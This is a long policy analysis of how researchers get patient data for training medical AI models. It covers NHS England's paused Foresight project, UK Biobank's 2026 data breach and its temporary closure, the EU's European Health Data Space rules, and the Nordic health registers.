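The team announced the model in May 2025. On 29 May a joint committee of the Royal College of General Practitioners and the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, wrote to NHS England. The committee's members had not known that GP data collected for Covid research was being used to train an AI model. They asked NHS England to refer itself to the ICO and to stop processing the data in the meantime. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the Royal College, stressed in its statement that GPs are data controllers and wanted to be sure nobody was using the data "beyond its scope". NHS England paused the project within days.

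NHS England replied, in Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), that a GP advisory group had reviewed the data sharing agreement, that only approved researchers worked on the data, and that staff checked every result before it was released. medConfidential answered that the advisory group discussed the agreement in June 2020 and July 2021, before Foresight began in 2023. Both accounts can be true, because the group reviewed the agreement as a whole and the data science centre's own board then approved individual projects under it, including Foresight.

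The two sides also disagree about whether Foresight was Covid research. Ellershaw's slides repeatedly state that the data were available only for that purpose, and the planned tests were consistent with it. But only one of the three aims they list concerns Covid. The others were to show that the NHS can train AI on national data and to stimulate debate about using such data to improve all patient care. The May 2025 announcement also described broader uses, including predicting heart attacks and new diagnoses. The GPs' representatives had good reason to ask whether permission given for an emergency covered these other aims.

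There is also a dispute about whether the records still counted as personal data. The researchers described them as de-identified, and DESIblitz reports NHS England's position that they were anonymised and so outside the GDPR. medConfidential points out that they were pseudonymised, which leaves them personal under ICO guidance. It gives the example of a woman with three children whose name has been removed. The dates of the three births probably match nobody else in the dataset, so anyone who knew them could read the rest of her history. medConfidential is right about the legal status of pseudonymised data, but the project had strong safeguards against this kind of intrusion, including a locked environment and vetted users.

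The pause also affected other projects. According to medConfidential, NHS England ended the centre's power to approve its own projects and sent the pending ones to its independent Advisory Group for Data, which at first declined to support most of them. medConfidential's 2026 article *The Adolescent Health Study* reports that the ICO treated NHS England, not HDR UK, as the data controller, so the complaint against HDR UK lapsed.

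The Foresight team published a preprint in August 2026. In a passage that medConfidential quotes, the researchers write that before the pause they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full dataset, generated predictions of Covid outcomes and begun to evaluate them. They had not yet asked to export the results, so the preprint gives no checked figures for how well the model predicts, though it shows that training on a whole nation's records is technically possible. The researchers conclude that the approach needs transparent governance, public engagement and trials in real clinics.

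In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the campaign group medConfidential asks what supported the confident claims of May 2025 if no results had left the environment. The group would keep such models inside permanently and release only the knowledge gained, such as a finding that a drug helps one group of patients more than another. That would work for a discovery about treatment, but it works badly for a model meant to forecast each new patient's health, because a hospital has to run the model to get the forecast.

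NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* still lists the project as paused. Since the pause, Epic has published results from its first models and trained a successor four times the size.

### GP data for people who agreed

For more than 15 years, UK Biobank had no central way to get the GP records of its volunteers in England, though it could in Scotland and Wales. The volunteers had consented to the use of their medical records. The government removed this obstacle on 17 February 2026 (Digital Health News, *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research*, 2026). NHS England will supply coded GP data and take on the legal liability that had deterred practices from sharing it. Genomics England, which sequences patients' genomes, and Our Future Health, a newer and larger volunteer cohort, will also receive data on participants who consented.

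The data exclude the notes and letters from GP appointments. UK Biobank expects the data to double its recorded cases of some conditions that GPs mostly handle, such as dementia, depression and arthritis. The government required its own approval of the security of UK Biobank's platform before researchers could get the data, and this requirement looked more demanding after the leak that April.

Consent did not satisfy everyone. medConfidential objects that a legal direction in 2026 allowed the reuse of GP data that practices had handed over on the promise that it would be used only for Covid. Its coordinators, Booth and Smith (2026), also warn in *medConfidential Bulletin, 22nd May 2026* that the Health Bill, which would create a single patient record, would let ministers set the rules for access to it and may weaken the opt-out. A single record would remove much of the difficulty that separate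 data controllers cause for researchers, but it would also remove the GPs' power to object, which halted Foresight.

### The test project

A team that wants one million linked records would probably start with the Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD), a research service run by the UK's medicines regulator. Its Aurum database holds anonymised GP records of about 49 million patients in England, according to HERON-UK's *Data partners*, and CPRD can link many of these records to hospital data. The service already has ethics approval for research on anonymised records, so the team would submit a protocol, pay a fee and wait for a panel to judge whether the study would benefit patients and public health. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) used CPRD data obtained this way. Its code is public, but the data licence did not allow the raw data to be shared.

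Researchers have trained a generative model on 7.6 billion coded events from 23 million UK primary care patients, using records from the Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD). To publish the weights, the team would have to convince CPRD that this particular model's weights reveal nothing about individual patients.

A large hospital trust could be a simpler place to start, because it controls its own records. The first version of Foresight was trained on the records of 1.5 million patients at King's College Hospital, well above the target. But a team using only those records would miss most of what happens in GP surgeries, and so most of the early history of chronic disease.

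NHS England's own data environment has the widest coverage and the strictest rules on what can leave. According to Ellershaw's slides, the Foresight model and its predictions must stay inside, and medConfidential reported in July 2025 that NHS England had refused every request to take the model out. A team working there on the same terms could publish its code and, after checks, its accuracy figures, but a hospital elsewhere could not run its model.

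## Why did UK Biobank open to the world, and why did it close in 2026?

From the start, UK Biobank had the consent of everyone in it, which the national collections of GP records lacked. Its half a million volunteers visited assessment centres, where they answered questions about their health and habits, had measurements taken and gave biological samples. They also agreed that researchers could follow their medical records for health research in the public interest. Those researchers could work for a university or company in any country, and all would get access on the same terms.

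The volunteers got no treatment in return, so the value of their contribution depended entirely on the research that came out of it. That was the main argument for letting as many good teams as possible use the data. The Medical Research Council (MRC), a public funder that helped to found UK Biobank, and the charity Wellcome backed this approach. When newspapers asked why researchers in China could use the data, UK Biobank replied that the government supported it too.

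UK Biobank opened access in 2012. An institution had to show a record of health research and be based in a country not under British, American or EU sanctions. It then described its project and signed a standard, non-negotiable three-year contract. It had to publish its findings and return its results to UK Biobank for others to use. Projects didn't need separate ethics approval because UK Biobank's approval covered them.

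Until 2016, UK Biobank gave applicants only the data they needed to answer a specific question. In 2016 and 2017, as genetic data became available, it began to supply broad datasets for exploratory work, and applications from abroad rose sharply, especially from the United States. The change in access mattered a great deal for AI, because a team trying to predict a thousand diseases at once could hardly have worked under the old rule. UK Biobank also sought users, and in 2019 the head of the MRC and a senior Wellcome official attended a meeting in Beijing to encourage Chinese researchers to apply.

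### From downloads to a platform

At first, approved researchers downloaded copies of de-identified files to their own computers and promised to keep them secure, not share them, and delete them when the project ended. The secure environments that NHS researchers use today did not exist in 2012. By mid-2024, more than 4,000 projects had received copies.

This arrangement ended because sequencing all 500,000 participants produced petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), far too much to send out. Wellcome provided £20 million for a cloud platform, the Research Analysis Platform, which opened to all approved researchers in September 2021. UK Biobank's *Innovative cloud-based research analysis platform launched to increase scale and accessibility* (2021) names the American company DNAnexus as the software supplier and Amazon as the computing supplier. Whole genomes never left the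 platform, but researchers could still download most of the other data.

In 2024 UK Biobank began requiring new projects to work on the platform, and by August engineers had marked every file it supplied there as non-downloadable. About 3,000 existing projects could keep the copies they already had until their contracts ended, the last in April 2027. Medical imaging researchers objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed, so UK Biobank created exemptions. About 200 institutions still had one in 2026.

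Researchers also had to be able to download their results, because journals require them. The platform blocked downloads of UK Biobank's own files but did not inspect files that researchers made. Apart from their training and contract, nothing stopped researchers from altering a table of participants, saving it under a new name and downloading it as if it were a result.

An airlock, which checks files before they leave the platform, would have closed this gap. UK Biobank estimated that checking files by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, and chose to develop an automated system. It worked on the specification through 2025 and advertised for a supplier on 12 February 2026 in *“Airlock” Output Checking System* (2026). By then it had agreed with NHS England and the government to keep GP data off the platform until the checks existed. UK Biobank therefore knew about the risk but accepted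 it for the hospital diagnoses of half a million people.

### What Delphi-2M owed to open access

Delphi-2M, which Shmatko and colleagues published in *Nature*, is an example of what a team could build on these terms. UK Biobank had already combined GP records, hospital records, death certificates and participants' own reports to identify each person's first diagnosis of each disease. The team listed these diagnoses with the person's age at each, and added sex, body weight, smoking and alcohol use. It trained the model on four-fifths of the participants, using only their records up to mid-2020.

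The team started from the design of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. A language model needs to know the position of each word in a text, and Delphi-2M instead uses the person's age at each event. It also estimates time directly, whereas Epic's models treat a gap as one more event to predict. For every possible next event *i*, it outputs a rate λᵢ, and the sum of all the rates is Λ. Two predictions follow from these numbers:

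- the chance that the next event is *i* is λᵢ / Λ;
- the average wait until the next event, whatever it is, is 1 / Λ.

If the rate for stroke is 0.01 a year and the rates for everything else add up to 0.04, the total rate is 0.05. The model then predicts that the next event will come in 20 years on average, with a 20% chance that it will be a stroke. Training adjusts the model to give a high probability to the events that actually came next and to their timing. The team also scattered artificial "no event" entries through each history, about one every five years, so the model could learn from long stretches of good health.

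To simulate a person's future, the program uses each possible event's rate to draw a random waiting time for it, adds the earliest event to the history, and repeats until death or a chosen age. Each simulated diagnosis changes the rates for the next, so the model can represent how one illness leads to others.

Shmatko and colleagues then compared the model's predictions with what happened to participants after mid-2020. The model was about as accurate as existing scores built for single diseases, although a standard blood test predicted diabetes better. The result is impressive mainly because one model covered so many diseases.

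The Danish records could not move to Britain or Germany, so testing Delphi-2M on them meant sending the trained weights to Denmark. The same test would be impossible for Foresight, which has to stay inside NHS England's secure environment. Open access therefore gave an international team the records for Delphi-2M and also let the team check the model in another country.

### Accidental postings before the breach

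UK Biobank was already dealing with a different kind of leak in early 2026. Journals commonly ask researchers to publish the code behind an analysis, and some researchers uploaded participants' data with their code to sites such as GitHub. *The Guardian* reported on this on 14 March, and its example of a re-identified participant was a person who had cooperated. UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, wrote to participants that nobody had been "unwillingly identified" as far as UK Biobank could tell (Collins, 2026, *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*).

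These researchers made mistakes with copies that UK Biobank had allowed them to hold. The sellers in April took new copies from the platform, knowing they had no right to. An airlock would have stopped the sellers, but it has no effect on files that left years earlier.

Many downloaded files remain. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download data before the change in 2024. By June 2026, about 700 of them had not confirmed that they had deleted their files, although their contracts had ended. Some may have deleted the files without confirming it, but UK Biobank couldn't say which, even though its contract gave it the right to audit them.

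### The breach of April 2026

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to warn that its participants' data were for sale on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most of the listings offered either help with analysis or summary statistics that anyone could download for free, but three appeared to offer individual participants' records.

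The Oversight Committee that UK Biobank set up published its account in June. For the first listing, staff posed as a buyer and obtained screenshots. The seller was offering tables on all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses. Staff could trace the data to its source by matching the participant codes in the screenshots to UK Biobank's records of what it gave each project.

| Listing | Traced to | How the data left, as far as is known |
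|---|---|---|
| 1 | Second Xiangya Hospital | A postgraduate who was not registered on the project used a colleague's login |
| 2 | Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital and China-Japan Union Hospital, with a second dataset from a project at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital | Unexplained |
| 3 | Tongji Hospital | A temporary employee who was not registered used a researcher's account |

In the two cases that have been explained, the person who took the data got in with a colleague's login and had never been vetted by UK Biobank. The files were tables of health information, which passed as results because the people who exported them had altered them first.

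The committee believes that nobody bought the data, but it had few ways to find out. It relied heavily on what the hospitals reported, and it doesn't know who the sellers were or what they wanted. A contractor for UK Biobank did obtain an extract from the third listing. medConfidential (2026) wrote that the data have "all leaked" and that the committee's report informs nobody of this. The published evidence doesn't show that all the data leaked, although the first seller claimed to have everyone's records and the committee cannot rule out other copies.

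Alibaba removed the listings after the British and Chinese governments became involved. On 23 April a minister told the House of Commons about the breach, and UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone at the government's request. Soon after midday it told 28,582 researchers by email that it was suspending access and expected to reopen in early May. Researchers replied that they would miss thesis deadlines and funded projects.

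UK Biobank was slower to tell participants, sending its first emails on 28 April and its last letters on 7 May. The committee found that people who had learned of the breach from the news were the most upset. Even so, only 158 of the roughly 425,000 participants UK Biobank could contact had confirmed their withdrawal by 22 May. Earlier newspaper reports about researchers in China, who then had lawful access, had led to 166 withdrawals. Far more patients opted out of the GP data plan in 2021, but unlike UK Biobank's volunteers, they had never chosen to join.

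### What the committee recommended

UK Biobank accepted all nine of the committee's recommendations. Under two of them, the board now has a standing committee that must hear of an incident within 24 hours, and UK Biobank must be able to contact every participant on the same day. Three others call for an outside review of its systems, a full review of how it grants access and punishes misuse, and a dedicated team to look for leaked data.

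The sixth and seventh address the two ways data escaped. UK Biobank must get old downloads deleted, audit the deletions, and put an airlock on the platform. In the last two, the committee asked for research into the risk of re-identification and a fresh decision by the board on how much risk to accept. It also warned that the weights of a model trained on participants' data could be used to reproduce some of those data.

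The committee expects an airlock to make a repeat of the breach impossible, and it should stop anyone exporting a table of half a million people. But colleagues could still share logins, which would let unvetted people look at the records on the platform.

The committee's independent adviser noted that UK Biobank's own monitoring had detected none of the listings. UK Biobank might never have known about them without the email of 14 April. A year earlier, it had assured participants that it had "multiple tools" to detect threats to their data.

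### Reopening and the new guidance

Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, announced a return in stages from September. Only researchers and institutions that had completed their training, filed their annual reports and deleted the data from finished projects would regain access. At first they could run analyses but not download anything. Staff would begin checking a limited number of results by hand later in the year, and an automated system would follow in early 2027. In the committee's more detailed timetable, the AI-based part of that system is not ready until between April and June.

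UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* added two conditions that UK Biobank could not meet by itself. Outside experts had to confirm that the platform was secure, and the public bodies that supply health records had to be satisfied. UK Biobank commissioned the outside review under a July contract, according to its *Security Review following a data incident* (2026). The platform had not reopened by the end of September. Collins wrote on 22 October that a security firm had approved the platform and that UK Biobank was waiting for the government and the national data providers, according to *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) by the Chinese business news outlet Caixin.

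The platform was still closed in mid-November, nearly seven months after the shutdown. The latest sign of progress is the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), an invitation to a meeting on 16 December about the "staged reopening" and what researchers will be able to take off the platform. UK Biobank has accepted no new projects since the closure, though it hoped to resume in late 2026. It has delayed its next data release to the first half of 2027 (UK Biobank, *When will there be any new data releases?*, 2026).

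UK Biobank banned the four hospitals in the table that it linked directly to the listings, and may reconsider the two in the unexplained case when its investigation ends. It has announced no separate terms for other Chinese institutions, although Caixin reports that UK Biobank will examine the identity, qualifications and data management of all users more closely.

The government may start to treat applications for data differently depending on the country they come from. On the day of the shutdown, the minister promised guidance on the control of research data, in a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 23rd April 2026* (2026). On 2 July the Department of Health and Social Care issued *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), which applies to holders of human genomic data that receive government funding. These include UK Biobank, which has the MRC among its main funders.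 The guidance covers how holders should decide on applications, what security they need, and what they should consider when an application comes from abroad. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) describes the guidance's main measures as secure environments, controls on international access and protections that follow the Five Safes.

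The guidance concerns genomes, but the files on Xianyu were tables of health records, and whole genomes had never been downloadable. Its larger effect may be on the equal access for researchers everywhere that volunteers agreed to, because a holder that follows the guidance has to consider an applicant's country.

A team could not start the test project at UK Biobank now, because new applications are closed and the collection has only half of the million participants the project calls for. A team already approved for a smaller version could train its model on the platform once the platform reopens. It could publish the weights only if they passed UK Biobank's new checks, which are designed to find participants' records in tables.

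### Was the trust misplaced?

Critics had complained about UK Biobank well before April. BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* lists earlier scandals, including one in which a group promoting racist pseudoscience was filmed in 2024 claiming to have the data. It also cites academics who argue that the consent forms and leaflets left volunteers unaware of such risks. medConfidential had studied UK Biobank since 2023, at Collins's invitation, and concluded in its *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that safeguards "promised in theory are undermined in practice". The breach confirmed this for exports and deletion, where the main safeguard was a researcher's promise.

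The BMJ article, though critical, also counts more than 18,000 scientific papers from UK Biobank by researchers in 60 countries. A scientist commenting on the committee's report for the Science Media Centre called UK Biobank the world's most important resource for studying how diseases work, and warned against treating every researcher as a risk. Some volunteers agree. Before the breach, one member of UK Biobank's participant panel wrote that she had worried about the number of applications from China but had come to think that refusing people for their nationality would be "petty and discriminatory".

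UK Biobank also says it knows of no participant identified against their will in 14 years. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who secretly identified a participant would have little reason to announce it.

Most of the science depended on letting many teams apply and giving them detailed data quickly. The case that it also depended on letting files leave unchecked is much weaker. Downloads were the only practical method in 2012, but from 2021 UK Biobank had a platform that offered an alternative. It took three more years to make the platform the default, and there was still no airlock to check outgoing files when the sellers exported their tables in 2026. If a checker costs £50,000 a year, the 80 staff UK Biobank thought it needed for this would have cost about £4 million annually. That is a lot for a charity, but Wellcome had given five times as much to set up the platform.

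Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, similarly concludes from the breach that the problem was the lack of control over data once UK Biobank had approved a project, not international or commercial use in itself. Inoue wants oversight to continue for as long as anyone holds the data. For UK Biobank, that would mean starting with the 700 institutions that have yet to confirm deleting their copies.

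## What will the European Health Data Space change?

Researchers who want patient records from several EU countries have to satisfy different rules in each, although one data protection law, the GDPR, applies in all of them. The European Health Data Space (EHDS) will give them a single procedure for accessing most kinds of health data. It opens to researchers in March 2029, and in late 2026 much of the preparation had not been done.

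### One data protection law, many sets of rules

Under the GDPR, a research team needs two justifications to process health or genetic data. The first is one of the legal bases required for all personal data, such as consent, a task in the public interest, or the team's own "legitimate interests". The second is an exception to the ban on processing special-category data, which includes health and genetic data. One exception covers scientific research, but it depends on an EU or national law with suitable safeguards, and member states may add further conditions for health and genetic data.

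Governments have used this freedom in different ways. In 2018 Ireland made explicit consent the normal requirement for health research, and researchers who can't obtain it must ask a committee for an exemption. In France, researchers can often inform patients and let them object. Finland has a national permit authority that can release records without consent.

Rules can also differ within one country. Germany's Medical Informatics Initiative, which prepares university hospitals' records for research, wanted patients at all of them to sign the same broad consent form. The hospitals answer to data protection authorities in different states, so those authorities had to agree on the wording. They did so in April 2020, more than two years after the initiative's main phase began. The Belgian project to link genomes with population data treated broad consent as already ruled out, so a study covering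 both countries might have to justify the same analysis in two ways.

### Who must share, and for what

*Regulation (EU) 2025/327*, which the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted in February 2025, requires health data holders to hand over the data a project needs once an access body approves the project. These holders can be public or private, and include hospitals, care homes, registers, research institutes, drug and device companies, and makers of wellness apps.

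Individual researchers and microenterprises (businesses with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover) are exempt from the duty to share health data. Many GP practices are that small, so a dataset could miss much of the milder illness that GPs record. Governments can close this gap by extending the duty to small practices.

The duty covers 17 categories of data, including medical records, insurance claims, genomes, disease registers, completed clinical trials and biobanks. Researchers can use the data for teaching, for improving care, and for scientific research that benefits patients or health services. Such research includes "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms" and can be privately funded. A company can therefore apply to train a commercial model, although a busy access body may handle applications from public institutions first.

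Nobody may use the data to make decisions that harm the people it describes, such as refusing them a job or raising their insurance premiums. The regulation also bans using it for advertising or for developing harmful products such as tobacco or weapons. A government can block other uses that conflict with its national ethics rules, but it can't use those rules to bring back a consent requirement.

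### Permits, deadlines and fees

Each member state must set up at least one health data access body, a public office that judges applications and issues permits. Applicants explain their purpose, the data they need, how long they need it and what computing tools they will use. They get anonymised data unless they show that the work requires pseudonymised records, as training a model on patient histories usually would. The key that links those records to people stays with the access body or a trusted third party.

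| Step | Normal limit | With extension |
|---|---|---|
| Access body decides on a complete application | 3 months | 6 months |
| Data holder delivers the data | 3 months | 6 months |
| Access body prepares the data and opens access | 2 months | Longer if the body specifies |
| Total | 8 months | 14 months or more |

A data holder that delivers late can be fined for each day of delay. Applicants can complain if the access body causes the delay, but the complaint goes to an access body. Governments may designate hospitals or registers with good facilities as "trusted" holders, which assess applications to use the data they hold. This procedure is meant to be simpler, but the rules allow four months for a decision instead of three.

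A team that wants data from several countries will file one application, which goes automatically to every access body concerned. The EHDS harmonises the application form and the criteria, but each body still decides for itself. It may recognise a permit from another country but doesn't have to.

Access bodies can charge fees in proportion to their own costs and the data holder's cost of compiling the data. Countries may offer discounts to universities, public bodies and microenterprises. Every two years, the bodies must publish the average number of days from applying for data to getting access, and the number of AI applications developed with the data. No comparable cross-country figures exist today, and these would make it much easier to test whether access rules affect the pace of medical AI development.

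### Inside the secure environment

Successful applicants will work in a secure environment. Only people named in the permit may enter, each with an individual login, and the environment must keep records of what they do. The law also requires an airlock, which UK Biobank's platform lacked. This means the access body must review every download request, and users may download only non-personal data.

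Extracting personal data or trying to re-identify someone can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An access body can also exclude the offender from the system for up to five years. A permit lasts as long as the project needs, up to ten years, and can be extended once by up to ten more. The data must be deleted from the environment within six months of the permit's expiry.

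### What patients can refuse

The Commission's original 2022 proposal gave patients no right to refuse secondary use of their data. The final law lets anyone opt out at any time without giving a reason, and change their mind later. The opt-out applies only to permits issued afterwards, so projects that an access body has already approved can keep using the person's data and any models trained on it.

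Governments may also create an exception to the opt-out, but only for public bodies with health tasks and those working on their behalf. These bodies could use it only for purposes such as monitoring epidemics or research of important public interest, and only if they can't get the data in time by other means. A company developing its own product could not use it.

Under the EHDS, countries will no longer be able to require consent for the secondary use of health data. In Ireland, researchers normally need a patient's explicit consent today, but patients who object will have to opt out instead. Member states can still impose stricter safeguards on genomes and other molecular data, and on data from wellness apps and biobanks, so some national differences will remain in the data that AI developers in biology want most.

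### Dates and preparations

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | The regulation enters into force |
| 26 March 2027 | Deadline for governments to name their access bodies and for the Commission to set the main technical rules |
| 26 March 2029 | Secondary use begins for medical records, claims, registers and biobanks |
| 26 March 2031 | Genomes and other molecular data, clinical trials, research cohorts, and data on social and environmental influences on health follow |
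| 26 March 2035 | Countries outside the EU can join the cross-border network |

The Commission sets the technical details through implementing acts, which are binding rules made under the regulation. By mid-October 2026 it had published the first three substantive ones, according to *EHDS* (2026) in the Dutch trade publication ICT&health. Only one, on how data holders should describe their datasets, concerns research. The other two serve patient care across borders. Macdonald's *EU sets digital ID rules for cross-border health data exchange* (2026) describes one of these, which will link patient and clinician logins to the EU's digital identity system from 2027.

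The acts that matter most to AI developers were still missing at that point. They will set the application template and the requirements for secure environments, including the tools available to researchers there. Forschungsdaten.info's *EU-Kommission* reports that the Commission has asked for comments on a draft covering HealthData@EU, the network that will connect the national bodies.

Finland's permit authority already does much of what the regulation requires, and France and Germany have national offices they can build on, but other governments have to set up an access body almost from nothing. Around 130 officials and project staff discussed the remaining work at a workshop in 2026. ICT&health's *EHDS gaat van Europese regels naar uitvoering in de praktijk* summarises their conclusion that guidelines alone will not be enough, and that access bodies also need more capacity, shared templates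 and trial runs, especially for projects that combine data from several countries.

SHAIPED, a three-year project with €4 million of EU funding and participants from 11 member states, is testing how access bodies could support AI medical devices from development to use. It is studying the existing rules first, then trying out procedures on real cases, partly with synthetic data. Its recommendations are due when it ends in 2028, which leaves access bodies about a year at most to act on them.

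### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The Commission has meanwhile tried to loosen the GDPR itself. Its Digital Omnibus of November 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*) is a package of amendments to several digital laws. Two of its proposals affect medical AI.

One proposal in the Digital Omnibus would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that pseudonymised records no longer counted as personal for an organisation without the means to identify anyone. A company that received coded hospital records while the hospital kept the key could have fallen outside the GDPR. This would have brought European law close to the American treatment of de-identified data. When the Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, it kept the existing definition and proposed standards for pseudonymisation instead, as White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating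 stance*.

The other proposal, which survived, would add an article confirming that developers may train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Many already do so, although lawyers have disputed whether it is legal (Cornelißen 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). People would keep a right to object. But health data need two justifications, and legitimate interest supplies only the first. The Commission also proposed an exception for sensitive data that remain in AI training material despite efforts to keep them out. This would help developers of general chatbots more than teams that deliberately train on patient records.

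Privacy advocates and employers both dislike the Council's text. The Austrian privacy group noyb called it "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026) and sees the AI article as a huge loophole. The Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that simplification had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the text, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, but its political groups were still far apart in October, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). The Council and the Parliament can start negotiating only after the Parliament has settled its position.

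The Biotech Act, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, has narrower data provisions. They mainly concern clinical trials, where EU countries now differ on the legal basis for handling participants' data. The proposal would set one legal basis for the whole EU and make it easier for sponsors to reuse trial data in later research. It also provides for collections of high-quality biological data on which developers could train AI. Drug companies with their own trials would gain most, while teams seeking hospital records would still depend on the EHDS or on national rules. Like the omnibus, the act needs approval from both the Parliament and the Council.

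### Will Europe get a competitive data market?

Supporters expect a great deal from the EHDS. *The European Health Data Space moves European competitiveness from myth to market*, a 2026 journal article published by the European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies, describes Europe as "uniquely positioned to become a global leader" in health data. The EU has about 450 million residents, most of them covered by public health systems that keep records for life.

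The better argument for the EHDS is that it could open health data to more developers. Epic can turn projects away from Cosmos, but a hospital or company that holds data under the EHDS can't refuse an approved project. A start-up in Portugal can also request Danish records without first finding a Danish partner. If the access bodies work as intended, this would be an advantage over the American system for small companies and universities.

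American developers already have their data. Epic had trained two generations of models by 2026, while European teams cannot apply for data through the EHDS until 2029, or until 2031 if they need genomes. Europe can pool data without waiting for the regulation. EUCAIM, a cancer imaging platform, has collected more than 60 million images from over 150,000 patients, according to *Can we balance AI innovation in healthcare with data privacy* (2026), published by the European Parliament's European Science-Media Hub. Such projects depend on hospitals choosing to join, a limitation that a legal duty would remove.

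Hospitals will bear part of the cost. They must describe their datasets for a public catalogue, check the descriptions every year and extract data on request, usually within three months. Fees can cover the work for a particular request, but hospitals must describe their datasets even if no one applies to use them. The Commission estimated in 2022 that better use of health data for research, innovation and policy would be worth about €5.4 billion over ten years. That is little more than one euro a year per EU resident, so a fairly modest rise in hospitals' costs could offset much of the gain.

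Drug and device companies have a different worry, because the duty also covers data protected by patents or trade secrets. A competitor could apply to see the results of a completed trial. The access body must take protective measures and refuse access if a serious risk remains. That body, not the company, makes the decision, so its officials will need to understand a dataset's commercial value to judge the risk well. They might refuse too many applications or too few, and either could influence where companies run trials.

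The hardest objection to answer is that the law weakens patients' control to get complete data. Governments must inform the public about the right to opt out, and how well they do so will probably matter more than how the right is worded. If patients in a small member state learned about it late and opted out in large numbers, as patients in England did in 2021, the country's dataset could be badly skewed before the first developer applied to use it.

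### The test project

Suppose a European university team applies on 26 March 2029, the first day it can, to train a model on one million linked patient records from a single country. Training an algorithm for use in health care is a permitted purpose, and the team can argue that averages or anonymised tables would not be enough. The team doesn't need patients' consent. The access body must estimate the fee before it issues a permit, and the team can withdraw at that stage and pay only the costs already incurred.

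If everyone meets the normal deadlines, the team will see its data by 26 November 2029, or by late May 2030 with the standard extensions. The records would cover hospital stays, prescriptions and registers, but perhaps not small GP practices. Genomes would not be available until 2031 unless they came from a biobank. The access body would link the sources before giving the team access, so researchers would avoid the separate negotiations they would face in England or the United States.

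The team would train the model inside the access body's environment, using the computers available there. Applicants must list the computing resources they need, but a new access body doesn't have to own graphics processors just because an applicant lists them. NHS England's environment had none before Foresight.

The team must publish its results within 18 months of finishing, and the results may contain only anonymous data. It could do this by publishing a paper, its code and the model's accuracy figures. To publish the weights as well, it would have to convince the access body that they are not personal data, which European regulators assess case by case. The download rule was written for datasets and contains no separate test for a trained model. Until the Commission or the access bodies agree on such a test, an official who is unsure can refuse, and the model would stay where it was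 trained.

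## What have the Nordic registers produced?

Every resident of Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden has a personal identity number. Denmark's current number, a birth date followed by four digits, dates from 1968. Hospitals, pharmacies, tax offices and employers use it, so an official can connect a person's heart attack to a prescription, a job and a death certificate without matching names and addresses.

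To prepare data for a study, each register holder extracts the records the researchers need. A public authority then replaces the identity numbers with codes made for that project, which the researchers use to join the files. Denmark has recorded cancers nationally since 1943, and Norway, Finland, Iceland and Sweden have done so since the 1950s.

The law requires doctors and hospitals to report to the registers, and researchers usually don't need patients' consent to use the data. *No causal associations between childhood family income and subsequent psychiatric disorders* covers more than 650,000 Finns and relied on a permit from Statistics Finland instead of their consent. These rules, like those for Germany's cancer registry, keep the data complete but give people little say over how it is used.

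Complete registers are very good for comparing groups. Danish researchers followed 657,461 children and found no more autism among those who received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. A Swedish study of nearly 1.7 million girls and women found 88% less invasive cervical cancer among those vaccinated against HPV before age 17.

### Finland's permit authority

Finland passed an act on the secondary use of health and social data in 2019 and set up a permit authority, Findata, which began taking applications in 2020. Hospitals can still approve studies that use only their own records, but Findata decides on projects that combine data from several holders or need records from private clinics. This makes Finland's system the closest precedent for the European Health Data Space.

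Findata must decide within three months of receiving a complete application, according to the government portal Suomi.fi. Quantify (2025), a consultancy that applies for register data, reports that Findata made 340 decisions in 2024, with a median time of 82 days. Only 114 of these were new permits, and 183 were changes to existing ones. The median excludes the time data holders need to extract and deliver the records. Projects that need socioeconomic data may also have to wait for Statistics Finland. Its *Application processing queue* reports that applications for tailored data were queuing for about two months in 2026.

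In its early price lists, Findata charged €1,000 for a permit decision, or €3,000 for applicants from outside the European Economic Area. Data holders bill separately for extraction. The medicines regulator Fimea charges by the hour, and applicants must also arrange and pay for a secure environment (Fimea's *Data access authorisations*).

These environments must pass an audit. Brück, Sanmark and colleagues (2024), in *European health regulations reduce registry-based research*, counted nine that had passed, all in Finland. An international study would have to move its other countries' data into one of them or leave out the Finnish records.

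Researchers complained from the beginning. In a 2021 survey of 430 doctors that Brück and colleagues cite, 79% found the permit process more complex than before, 64% reported higher costs and 55% reported delays. Some 42% had decided against starting a study. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, so Brück and colleagues also counted permits. Based on the 2015 to 2019 trend, they estimated that four university hospitals would have approved about 587 register studies in 2023. The actual figure, including a share of Findata's permits, was about 312, or 46.9% lower.

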